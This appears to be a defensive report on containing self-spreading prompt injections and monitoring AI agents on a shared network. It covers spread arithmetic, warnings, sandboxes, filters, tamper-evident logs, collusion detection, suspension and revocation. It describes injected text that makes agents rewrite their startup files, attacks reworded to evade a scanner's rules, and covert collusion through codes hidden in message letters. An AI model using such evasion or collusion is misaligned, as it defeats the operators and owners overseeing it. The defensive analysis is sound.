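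Papadopoulos and colleagues began with a keyword search, which would miss subtle attempts, and they examined posts rather than private messages. Still, Moltbook's agents had many chances to obey one another. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local copy of Moltbook and failed to evolve a text that spread by persuasion alone. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash when the post got agents to run a script that rewrote their startup file. An operator should therefore worry more about links, scripts and add-ons than about persuasive text.

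### A simple model of spread

Whether a harmful message spreads depends on two numbers. Let c be the number of agents that read it, and p the chance that each reader acts on it and passes it on. The average number of new agents that each infected agent produces is then:

R = c × p

If 40 agents read each message and each has a 5% chance of passing it on, R is 2. One infected agent leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the tenth round adds 1,024. If the operator cuts the number of readers to 15, R falls to 0.75. Each round is then smaller than the last, and an average outbreak ends after infecting four agents, including the first.

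The threshold is 1/p readers, which is 20 in this example. If p were 0.55, as in the experiment with pairs of agents, two readers would be enough to keep the message spreading.

R is an average, so chance matters while an outbreak is small. Even with an R of 2, about one outbreak in five would die out by itself, but an attacker can try again.

### Where real networks differ

In the model, every reader is new to the message, c and p are the same for every agent, each agent passes the message on once, and no agent recovers. The first assumption has to fail eventually. On the invented network, an outbreak with an R of 2 would reach 16,383 agents by the thirteenth round, leaving only 3,617 to reach in the fourteenth. It would slow earlier if the same agents kept reading one another's posts.

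Reach is also uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a finding that the top 10% of Moltbook's posts received 96.64% of upvotes. This suggests that a few posts get most of the attention, although upvotes aren't a count of readers. If 99 agents have ten readers each and one has 3,010, the average is still 40, but a single message from the popular agent would infect about 150 others.

The chance of obeying the message varies by model. If half the agents have a 10% chance of passing it on and the rest never do, the average is still 5%. But if the vulnerable agents mostly talk to one another, R is close to 4 among them. The chance also changes over time, falling when agents reword the message and rising when they receive it repeatedly.

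Shared memory complicates c, because more agents can read a note over time. If three new agents read a poisoned note each day, 90 will have read it after a month.

Cleaning infected agents helps contain an outbreak but may not end it. Zhang and colleagues modeled 40,000 agents that each contacted five others per round and could become infected again after cleaning. When owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, at least 95% of all agents stayed infected. Cleaning half of them per round still left between 37% and 58% infected, depending on the model the agents ran. When each agent contacted only one other per round, cleaning half ended the outbreak. These are projections from laboratory success rates, so real infection rates would probably be lower, but they suggest that operators should limit contact between agents as well as clean infected ones.

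### Warnings and labels of origin

The easiest way to reduce p is to warn agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to agents' startup files that described self-spreading ideas and told agents not to comply. The warning stopped the spread, and some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the text. The researchers then tried to evolve a message that would defeat the warning, but none of the more than 150 versions they tested on Claude Haiku 4.5 spread beyond the first target.

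Zhang and colleagues had less success with warnings taken from OpenClaw users. General advice to be careful reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 55%, and adding an explicit rule against changing startup files at a stranger's request reduced it to 37%. The harmful text often ended up in the same file as the rule, and the model treated both as equally authoritative. With five contacts per round, a 37% success rate still gives an R of 1.85.

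The two studies used different models, attacks and warnings, so they don't show which difference mattered most. The operator should test its warning on the models its members use and measure false alarms. The successful warning tells agents to refuse any message that asks them to do something and pass the message on, but a depot may legitimately ask carriers to change their route and tell their subcontractors.

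An origin label identifies who wrote each piece of text an agent receives. The gateway can add these labels with little extra work because it has already authenticated the sender. *Prompt Infection* found that labels significantly reduced infections when combined with other defenses, such as marking outside text. But a label only helps if the model acts on it. When Zhang and colleagues told agents to treat other users' messages as data, not instructions, the attack success rate fell only from 55% to 53%.

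Labels are more useful to ordinary software. A shared memory can record who wrote each entry, which lets the operator find everything a compromised agent wrote. The memory can also keep strangers' notes out of the files that agents load automatically.

### Fixed formats and separation

A fixed message format can't carry an instruction. The haulier's agent could offer a lorry by choosing a vehicle type from a list and entering a date, a price and two postcodes. The gateway would reject anything else. In shared memory, the depot's closing time could be a field that accepts only a time of day. An attacker could still enter a false price or time, but couldn't tell the agent reading it to repeat it.

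A fixed format limits what agents can tell each other. A customs broker may need to explain an unusual problem that doesn't fit any of the fields, but adding even one free-text box for "remarks" would again give attackers a way to send harmful instructions. The format therefore suits routine offers and bookings better than negotiations.

For messages that need ordinary language, an owner can use one model to read and another to act. The first model reads the message but has no tools and can't send anything. It fills in a fixed form, which ordinary code checks, and the second model sees only the form and decides what to do. A planted instruction may trick the first model into entering the wrong price, but it never reaches the model that can post or pay. If the first model writes a free-text summary instead, it may copy the instruction into the summary. Using two models and a form adds a model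 call to every message and loses any detail that doesn't fit the form.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a related design in which a module screens outside text before it can influence the agent. They didn't measure how well this works, and they warn that attackers may find ways to manipulate the labels that separate trusted from untrusted text.

In tests, a sandbox ran an agent's tools in a temporary container and discarded any changed files at the end of the session. This reduced successful attacks to zero because the harmful text could not survive a restart. Limiting which commands an agent could run stopped the harmful commands, but infected agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the limit.

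The zero covers only whether agents spread the text after a restart. A sandboxed agent might still obey a message during the session in which it reads it. A sandbox also discards useful changes an agent makes to its own instructions, so the owner has to save those another way. Owners rarely use the sandbox at present. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had it turned on.

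### Filters and more resistant models

A filter examines messages and blocks those that look harmful. Hermes Agent, a rival to OpenClaw, has a scanner that checks new skills against more than 65 rules. It blocked Zhang and colleagues' original attacks every time. When the researchers rewrote the attacks to avoid the rules, all three versions passed without a warning. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for similar attacks on OpenClaw. Part of the difference is because Hermes loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it.

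This weakness is worse for self-spreading messages than for ordinary spam. An attacker can try different versions of a message until one gets through the filter, and every exact copy of that version will get through as well. R for that version is then still 2, even if the filter catches 95% of harmful messages overall, and not the 0.1 that the catch rate would suggest.

False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. If agents on the hypothetical network send two million messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it will block 2,000 harmless messages a day, or one per owner. Staff would need more than 33 working hours a day to review them at one minute each.

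AI developers can also train models to resist injections. GPT-Red, an AI that OpenAI uses to attack its own models, is a demanding test because it adapts each attempt to the previous response. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found working attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeed, according to The Decoder.

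The 0.038 figure is the share of attacks that work, which is different from p, the share of agents that obey one particular attack. An attacker can test many texts privately and release only the best one, which may work on most agents that run the same model. The figure also comes from OpenAI's own results for a single model, and a network's members will run many others. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

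### Delays and limits on reach

Delaying messages gives the operator time to quarantine infected agents, though it doesn't change R. Suppose R is 2, each round takes ten minutes, and staff notice the outbreak after two hours. By then, twelve rounds will have infected 8,191 agents. If the gateway holds every message for an hour, each round takes 70 minutes, and only three agents will be infected when staff step in. But an hour's delay would ruin a negotiation over a lorry that has to leave this afternoon. The operator could delay only posts with many readers or messages that contain links.

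Limiting how many agents can read each message reduces c directly, even if the attacker has found a text that defeats every filter. Caps on API calls don't limit readers, because one call can publish a post that thousands of agents read. The operator needs a separate limit on readers for each message, and another for each owner so that an attacker can't reach more agents by using more accounts. In shared memory, an expiry date also limits readers. The note with three readers a day would reach 15 agents if it expired after five days.

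Because R is a product, combining two moderate measures can achieve what neither would alone. The table assumes that a warning reduces p by 43%, the same proportion as the strongest warning that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Measure | Readers (c) | Chance (p) | R | New agents in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Warning | 40 | 0.0285 | 1.14 | About 4 |
| Limit of 25 readers | 25 | 0.05 | 1.25 | About 9 |
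| Warning and limit of 25 readers | 25 | 0.0285 | 0.71 | Fewer than 1 |
| Limit of 15 readers | 15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Fewer than 1 |

A limit would also hinder honest members, since a haulier with an empty lorry wants to reach as many customers as possible. The operator can avoid most of this problem by exempting messages in a fixed format, which can't carry instructions. It could release free-text posts in stages, showing each one to 15 agents first and to more after an hour if none of them has repeated it. With p at 0.05, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the first 15 will pass a harmful message on, so the first stage would miss almost half of such posts. It would catch more of the dangerous ones, because a higher p makes an early repeat more likely. Most of the successful texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved included an instruction to copy them word for word, which would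 make the repeats easy to find. An attacker could ask agents to reword the text instead, but in both studies rewording tended to weaken it.

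## Monitoring agents after they join

An operator that releases posts in stages has to notice when agents start repeating a post, so it needs a record of what every agent does. People can also use the record later to find out who was responsible.

### What to record

The table shows an entry for the $35 customs fee that agent B, the customs broker's agent, paid for the retailer.

| Field | Sample entry |
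|---|---|
| Time | 12 November, 14:02:07 UTC |
| Agent | agent-04417 (agent B) |
| Owner | owner-0931 (customs broker) |
| Principal | user-318 at owner-0655 (retailer) |
| Permission used | Grant 5520: pay up to $40 for shipment 912 |
| Request | Pay $35 filing fee to customs |
| Result | Allowed and paid |
| Task | task-77120 |
| Previous record | Agent A's delegation to agent B |

If the retailer disputes the payment, an investigator can follow the last row to the record in which agent A let agent B spend up to $40. That record points to an earlier one, in which user-318 approved up to $100 for agent A. The retailer's staff list shows that user-318 is the shipping manager.

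*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes linking records in this way. In one of its examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake.

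The July draft of AI-Auth, from the internet standards body IETF (2026), requires most of the fields in the table, along with a record of any risk assessment that influenced the decision and of any later revocation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the September version, now called AIMS, still requires a record of the action but not of its details, such as the recipient of an email. An operator should record those details too, because they may be needed to resolve a dispute. The entry should identify the token without including the token itself.

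Evidence of permission should come from the authorization server's records, not the agent's. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window, but the authorization server has no matching grant, so the log is evidence only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation.

A trace also fails if the agent uses a person's login or a shared key, which is common. In the survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as separate identities.

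### Keeping the log away from the agent

The service that receives a request should write the log entry, and agents should have no way to change it. An agent that can edit the log could delete records of its mistakes, and someone who hijacked the agent would have an obvious reason to delete evidence of the attack.

An agent's own record can be incomplete even if nobody tampers with it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the records kept by harnesses, the programs that run an agent's model and carry out its tool calls. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, a popular harness called SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's record left out tool calls the model had made.

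Readers often miss such problems. The researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records, fewer than either model, and 10% of the originals.

Keeping a second record outside the harness worked much better. In a later test, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On a shared network, the gateway can keep this second record for every request that passes through it, but not for messages that agents send each other directly.

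### How linked hashes reveal tampering

Linked hashes make later changes to the log detectable. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry has a number and a hash computed from that number, the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. For entry 102:

hash 102 = H(hash 101, 102, contents of entry 102)

Suppose someone changes a payment in entry 102 from $4,000 to $40. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash will find that it doesn't match the stored one. The person could replace the stored hash too, but the hash of entry 103 depends on the old hash, so the mismatch would move to entry 103. Deleting an entry would leave a gap in the entry numbers.

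Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry, recompute every later hash, and produce a consistent chain. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor, who can later compare it with the log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that the interval determines how much recent history an attacker could erase without immediate detection. If the operator of the invented network sends a hash every minute, that history is about 7,000 entries.

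An auditor may have to recompute millions of hashes to check one entry in a plain chain. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with a more efficient design that arranges the hashes in a tree. About 24 hashes would then be enough to prove that an entry is among the 10 million recorded that day.

Hashes can't reveal that an entry was never written, or show that an entry was true when it was recorded. When Dai and colleagues made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, its hash chain passed the check all 28 times.

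The operator could falsify its own log in the same way. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that a tamper-evident log still requires trust in the organization that runs it. The gateway could reduce this problem by returning a signed receipt for every request. If the operator left out an entry, the agent's owner could use the receipt to prove the omission.

The law leaves most of these choices open. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement starts to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Zhao also notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering either, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026).

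### Watching single requests

The simplest detectors check each request separately. They can catch a payment to an unknown account or a message that contains a password, and act before the request takes effect.

*Parallax* (2026) presents a system that checks agents' actions before they run, and tests it on 50 legitimate actions, such as reading files and sending email. With its default settings, the system blocked none. When its classifier was applied to every type of action, it blocked 18. Most of these errors happened because the classifier had learned to recognize planted instructions in text and mistook ordinary commands for them. The default result is weak evidence that the system would rarely block legitimate actions on a busy network. A detector that wrongly blocked 5% of requests would still have about an 8% chance of letting 50 in a row through.

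*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested whether a detector could tell that an agent was about to reveal a secret. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refused several times before giving in. The most accurate detector was a probe, a small program that reads the activity inside the model before the model writes its reply. When set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of leaks on Qwen3-32B. A commercial text monitor with no special training caught 26% at a similar setting.

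A network operator can't see inside other people's models but can read the messages agents receive. A simple text classifier trained on examples of leaks did almost as well as the probe. Given a leaking call and a harmless one from the same scenario and round, it ranked the leaking call higher 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the probe. This is encouraging for operators, but the tests used the same scenarios as the training examples. Raghav also found that stopping an agent at every alarm would have interrupted most harmless conversations.

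### Watching one agent over time

Some harm is visible only across a series of requests, such as a sudden burst of cancellations that are each permitted. To notice it, the operator needs a baseline of the agent's usual activity, such as its calls per hour, types of request, contacts and spending. A new agent has no history, so the operator can compare it with others in the same role. If the baseline adjusts automatically, an attacker can increase the agent's activity a little each day without setting off an alarm. The operator should also compare the agent's current activity with its activity when it was last approved.

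A language model can read an agent's record and look for subtler problems. *What Did the Agent Actually Do* (2026) tested whether three models could recognize decisions that an agent should have disclosed to its user. On one set of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 90% of these decisions but flagged 88% of the decisions that didn't need disclosure. On another set, GLM-5.3 caught 76% and wrongly flagged 12% when it used the paper's evidence-grounded method. That method improved detection in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight.

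*StepShield* (2026) reports better results from a model that judged whether agents had gone rogue. It caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78%. About 8% of the test cases were rogue, so roughly 60% of the model's alerts were correct. Rogue agents would probably be rarer on a real network. If 20 of the 20,000 agents on the invented network were rogue, the same model would catch 19 and flag about 1,120 harmless agents.

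### Watching patterns across agents

Copied text is the easiest group pattern to find. The operator can hash each message and count how many agents sent the same one, ignoring standard phrases and fixed-format offers. Reworded copies are harder to find because the operator has to compare messages for similarity. The invented network has about 200 million pairs of agents, so a comparison that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about 200 false matches each time it ran.

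Synchronized timing can show that one party controls several accounts. Li measured the gaps between comments by Moltbook's four most active commenters on 877 posts where at least two of them had commented. The gaps should vary widely if the accounts act independently, with many short ones and a few long ones, but many should be about the same length if one script runs the accounts in turn.

Agents can also act at the same time for innocent reasons. Moltbook told all its agents to fetch instructions about every four hours, and many hauliers' agents might respond within seconds to the same road closure. Similar timing is therefore stronger evidence of coordination when the accounts also share text or targets.

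In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated were found exchanging messages, according to METR findings reported by Biometric Update. Operators therefore need to monitor communication between agents as well as the agents themselves. A gateway can record which agents message each other and flag a group that suddenly starts communicating. It can also check shared memory for entries that only a few agents read. But it can't monitor messages sent outside the network. The only clue to those might be that several agents use the same information, such as a stolen password, even though it never appeared in a message on the network.

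Agents can also hide signals in ordinary messages. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) simulated 50 markets, some with colluding sellers. In one version, the first letter of a seller's message told its partner whether to keep or lower its price. A monitor that read one seller's messages found no collusion in any market, while one that read every seller's messages wrongly flagged nine of the ten markets that had none.

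Denamganaï proposes instead rerunning the partner with a reworded message to see whether its behavior changes, then doing the same with an uninvolved agent in its place. If the rewording changes the partner's behavior but not the outsider's, the message probably contains a code. The test can't detect codes based on a message's meaning, or collusion that needs no code. The operator would also have to rerun other people's agents, so the test is more practical for a company that runs all the agents itself.

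Some agents may be able to collude without exchanging messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by about 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends tracking results such as prices and bids for suspiciously stable patterns. Stable costs can also keep prices stable, so the operator should treat such a pattern as a reason to investigate, not as proof of collusion.

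### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily calls on the invented network are harmful. A detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the operator needs 42 people working eight hours a day to review them all. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 100,000, instead of the current one in 1,000 or so.

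The operator could instead act only on agents that receive several flags in a day. A harmless agent making 500 calls a day gets 0.5 false flags a day on average. If errors are independent, it has about a 1.4% chance of getting three or more in a day, so about 290 of the 20,000 agents would wrongly reach that threshold. The table compares different thresholds.

| Flags needed in a day | Harmless agents flagged | Chance of catching an agent that makes one harmful call |
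|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 7,900 | 99% |
| 2 | About 1,800 | 39% |
| 3 | About 290 | 9% |
| 4 | About 35 | 1% |

The three-flag rule works well against agents that keep misbehaving. If 20 agents made five harmful calls each, it would almost certainly catch all 20. If 100 agents made one each, it would catch only about nine, because each would also need two false flags that day. The rule therefore usually misses an agent that does all its damage in one call, such as a single large payment. It also misses many attacks that spread harmful calls across several days or across many accounts, as in a Sybil attack.

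Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A chemical company's agent may mention poisons in every message and set off the same false alarm each time. If the 10,000 false alarms all came from 1,000 such agents, at ten each, the rule would flag all 1,000 every day. Missed detections can repeat too, since an attacker who finds wording that the detector misses can use it a hundred times without being flagged.

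A busy agent that makes 5,000 calls a day would get five false flags on average, and would reach the threshold of three on about seven days out of eight. The operator should adjust the threshold to the number of calls each agent makes.

The best response to a flag depends on how much harm a call could do if the detector missed it. The operator might hold every flagged payment for review but investigate an agent for its messages only after three flags. If payments make up 1% of calls, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 payments a day, which one person could review in less than four hours.

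Software can also rank the remaining alarms for reviewers. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes doing this without changing the monitor's original decisions, because an alarm that looks false might not be harmless.

### Privacy and access to the log

The logs contain information about principals, many of whom have never dealt with the network. A travel company's customer may not know that the company's booking agent belongs to a network, but the logs could still show where the customer is going, with whom and at what price. The operator has to decide how much of this information to keep.

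| Approach | What the operator keeps | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging | Every call and its contents | Investigators can reconstruct almost any incident | Staff or a thief could read everything |
| Sampling | The contents of a small share of calls | Exposes less private information | Misses most isolated incidents |
| Access on demand | A short entry for every call, with its contents encrypted | Investigators can open what they need | Takes longer and depends on whoever holds the keys |

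Full logging is affordable, since at 2 kilobytes per call the hypothetical network would produce about 20 gigabytes a day. The greater concern is a leak like the one that exposed private conversations on Moltbook.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare harm. A 1% sample of the network's daily calls would include, on average, one of the 100 harmful ones. The sample would also rarely include every step of a task, so the operator could not usually trace a harmful call back to a person. Sampling whole tasks would fix the tracing problem, and it is useful for checking how agents normally behave.

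Access on demand is usually the best compromise. The gateway can check each message in transit, then encrypt the contents for storage. An outside auditor could hold the key and release it only for a specific incident. The agent's owner shouldn't be the only one with the key, because the owner may be under investigation.

Encrypting the contents still leaves a record of who dealt with whom and when. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a task number that follows work from one company to another can also reveal how many agents took part and how the work was organized. They suggest using different identifiers at different services where nobody needs to connect the records. This protects principals, but investigators can't trace a payment back to the person who approved it unless somebody keeps a protected list of which identifiers match.

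Short entries are also easy to guess from their hashes. If a payment was under $100, someone could hash each of the 10,000 possible amounts and find the match. The operator should add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it.

The operator also needs to delete old contents without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the contents, not the encrypted copy, so the system can erase that copy and still prove that the agent made the request and what the decision was.

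Deleting contents too early would hinder investigations. METR took three weeks to notice that its key had been stolen, and an operator that kept contents for only one week would have lost most of the evidence by then. Keeping contents for thirty days and short entries for a year is a reasonable starting point. Whenever someone opens stored contents, the system should record their name and reason in the same log, so that an auditor can check the operator's staff as well as the agents.

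## Suspending and removing agents

When monitors raise an alarm, the operator often has to act before it knows whether the alarm is real. On the invented network, the three-flag rule picks out about 290 harmless agents a day, and suspending them all would block about 145,000 legitimate calls. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organizations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down more than they need to. But waiting for proof is dangerous if a suspected agent is making payments in the meantime. The operator therefore needs both severe responses and mild ones that it can use on weak evidence.

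### From slowing an agent down to removing it

| Response | What the agent can still do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Everything, at two calls a minute | One automated alarm |
| Restrict | Everything except one kind of action, such as payments | Several alarms about that action, or one if nobody could undo it |
| Quarantine | Write messages, which the gateway holds for review | A log entry showing that the agent sent harmful text or obeyed a planted instruction |
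| Suspend | Nothing, but it keeps its record and history | A stolen key, or a staff member's finding of serious harm |
| Remove | Nothing, and the operator cancels its registration | Repeated harm after warnings, or deliberate deception by the owner |

Software can slow an agent down without human approval, because doing so by mistake does little harm. A limit of two calls a minute still allows 2,880 a day, almost six times what an average agent makes, but it cuts an attacker's maximum call rate by 97%. The limit would affect a harmless agent mainly during bursts of activity, when a task with 30 calls would take 15 minutes. Slowing an agent down doesn't prevent a single large payment, so the operator should restrict payments at the first serious alarm about them.

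The operator can skip steps. If someone steals the haulier's key, the operator should suspend the agent at once and reinstate it as soon as the haulier registers a new key.

Removal should depend on who was at fault. If someone else hijacked the haulier's agent with planted text, removing the agent punishes the haulier and leaves the text in other agents' memories. If the haulier planted the text, removing one agent leaves the haulier with nine others, so the operator should ban the haulier.

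A suspended agent may also leave work half finished. If the haulier's agent has accepted a lorry booking for Thursday, the operator should tell the retailer that it is in doubt and let the haulier's staff confirm it by hand.

### Appeals

The operator should notify the owner's contact directly, since a suspended agent can't pass on the message. The notice should name the rule, include the relevant log entries and explain how to appeal. It can leave out the detector's thresholds, because an attacker who knew them could stay below them. Someone other than the person who ordered the suspension should decide the appeal, perhaps within one working day for a suspension and two weeks for a removal. Until then, the agent could work in quarantine if the evidence against it is weak.

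The EU's Digital Services Act already sets similar requirements for many online platforms. These platforms must give reasons for suspending an account and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. They can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. The complaint rules exempt most small companies.

An owner who wins an appeal should get the agent's history back, and the operator should correct any warning it sent to other networks. If the case began with a false report from a rival, the operator should look at that rival's other reports.

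A hijacked agent should be tested before it returns to the network. National Law Review reports that new federal guidance recommends replaying an incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. After the owner has cleaned the agent's memory, the operator could resend the planted text, along with reworded versions, to the agent in a test copy of the network.

### Revoking permissions that have spread

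If the operator suspends agent A, the retailer's agent, the gateway refuses its calls, the registry marks its record as suspended, and the authorization server stops issuing tokens to it and cancels its refresh token. This can take a few seconds.

Tokens the server has already issued are harder to revoke, because a service can check a signed token without contacting the server. Jadhav reports that, according to NIST and CISA's token guidance, such tokens cannot always be revoked system-wide. A service can check each token with the authorization server, which OAuth calls introspection, or regularly download a list of revoked tokens. The server can also send a notice to every service that might receive the token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardizes these notices, so they can reach services run by other companies. The server should resend a notice until the recipient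 confirms receiving it.

Agent A has also let agent B, the customs broker's agent, pay up to $40 for shipment 912. If an attacker controlled agent A, that delegation may be part of the attack, but the token was issued to agent B in its own name and still works after agent A is suspended. A service that follows the token exchange standard won't refuse the token just because a suspended agent appears earlier in the delegation chain. The authorization server has to record which grant each token came from so that it can cancel everything agent A passed on, including permissions agent B has given to its own sub-agents.

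Revocation should not spread upward to the agent that delegated the permissions. If agent B is hijacked, agent A can keep its permissions and find another broker. If agent A is suspended while shipment 912 is at customs, the shipping manager can approve a new grant directly to agent B.

The operator can't revoke credentials that someone else issued. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop discussed how isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and services. They wanted more work on credential revocation and on containment based on an agent's permissions.

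Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarizes an analysis sponsored by the identity security company BeyondTrust, describes a leak at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had leaked. It said the leak affected 1.4% of users, and some users reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder, who might not know about the leak, had to request this. The analysis suggests that organizations measure how quickly they can list every credential a given agent can use. An operator could ask owners to practice making this list before an incident.

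### How many calls get through

Even on its own network, the operator needs time to stop an agent. Suppose a hijacked agent starts making harmful calls at the cap of 60 a minute. The monitor takes 5 minutes to detect it, staff take 10 minutes to decide, and the agent's token lasts up to 10 minutes more:

(5 + 10 + 10) × 60 = 1,500 calls

If services check for revocation at every call, the agent loses its last 10 minutes of access and makes only 900 calls. This requires 10 million lookups a day, or about 116 a second. One database can handle that many, but every service then depends on it. If the database fails, the services must either refuse all calls or accept calls from suspended agents.

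The table compares this with two cheaper measures, assuming that agents use ten services.

| Measure | Most harmful calls | Extra lookups or downloads a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the token to expire | 1,500 | None |
| Each service downloads a list of revoked agents every minute | 960 | 14,400 |
| Check at every call | 900 | 10 million |
| Slow the agent down when the alarm sounds, then wait for the token to expire | 340 | None |
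| Slow the agent down and check at every call | 320 | 10 million |

Slowing the agent down prevents the most calls because it also limits the agent while staff decide what to do. It works only for calls that pass through the gateway, which already counts them to enforce the cap. The gateway can store a suspension with the agent's count and read both together, so only services that agents reach directly need separate lookups. For those services, the downloaded list is usually enough, except for payments, which need a check at every call. If payments make up 1% of calls, these checks add at most 100,000 lookups a day.

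All these figures assume detection within 5 minutes and cover only one agent. An attacker who hijacked all ten of an owner's agents could make ten times as many calls. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. That is a good reason to automate the mild responses and let people decide on suspensions longer than a few hours.

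### Knight Capital

Stock markets had to deal with fast automated mistakes long before AI agents existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the best-known case, at the large American trading firm Knight Capital, in a 2013 order.

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange opened a new program for small investors' orders. Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician copied the code to only seven of the system's eight servers. The code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When orders with this setting reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg.

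Power Peg sent out a series of small orders to fill a customer's larger one. It was supposed to stop when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, so Power Peg kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of stock that it didn't want, sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own, and lost more than $460 million.

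Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms and staff didn't act on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the system was still running and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order.

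An operator can learn from this to stop an agent before diagnosing it. The operator should also make sure its limits block requests automatically and staff know who may shut an agent down.

### Limits before each order, and kill functions

The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, two years before Knight's failure. The rule requires a broker's software to check every order before it reaches an exchange, and to reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker generally has to control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's assurances. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

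More detailed EU rules took effect in January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends. After a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must disable it until a designated person turns it back on. Automated alerts must appear within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel its unfilled orders at every exchange, and it must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client produced each order. Exchanges must have kill functions too, which matters when a firm can't stop its own system.

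The operator of a shared network can copy much of this. It can check spending limits before each payment, and have one switch that blocks a single agent and another that blocks all of an owner's agents. It can also require a named person to reactivate blocked agents. The owner should have a switch too, since they may notice a problem first.

The comparison is weaker for messages. An order has a price and a quantity, so software can estimate the possible loss before sending it. Software can't calculate in the same way what the haulier would lose if its agent sent a price list to a competitor. A kill function also cancels only unfilled orders. Once another agent has read a harmful message, blocking the sender doesn't undo the damage, and the agent that read it may pass it on.

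An AI agent that loses one credential may try to reach its goal with another, whereas Knight's software had no way to look for another route to the exchange. Trading firms also need licenses and capital, while the owner of an agent on an open network may be a student who has neither. The trading rules are therefore a good model for payments and bookings but a poor one for conversations between agents.

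### Returning under a new name

A banned owner can come back by forming another company, borrowing a friend's identity or buying an account from an existing member. A bought account is especially useful to a cheat because it already has a good history. This is another reason to require a new registration when an agent changes owners.

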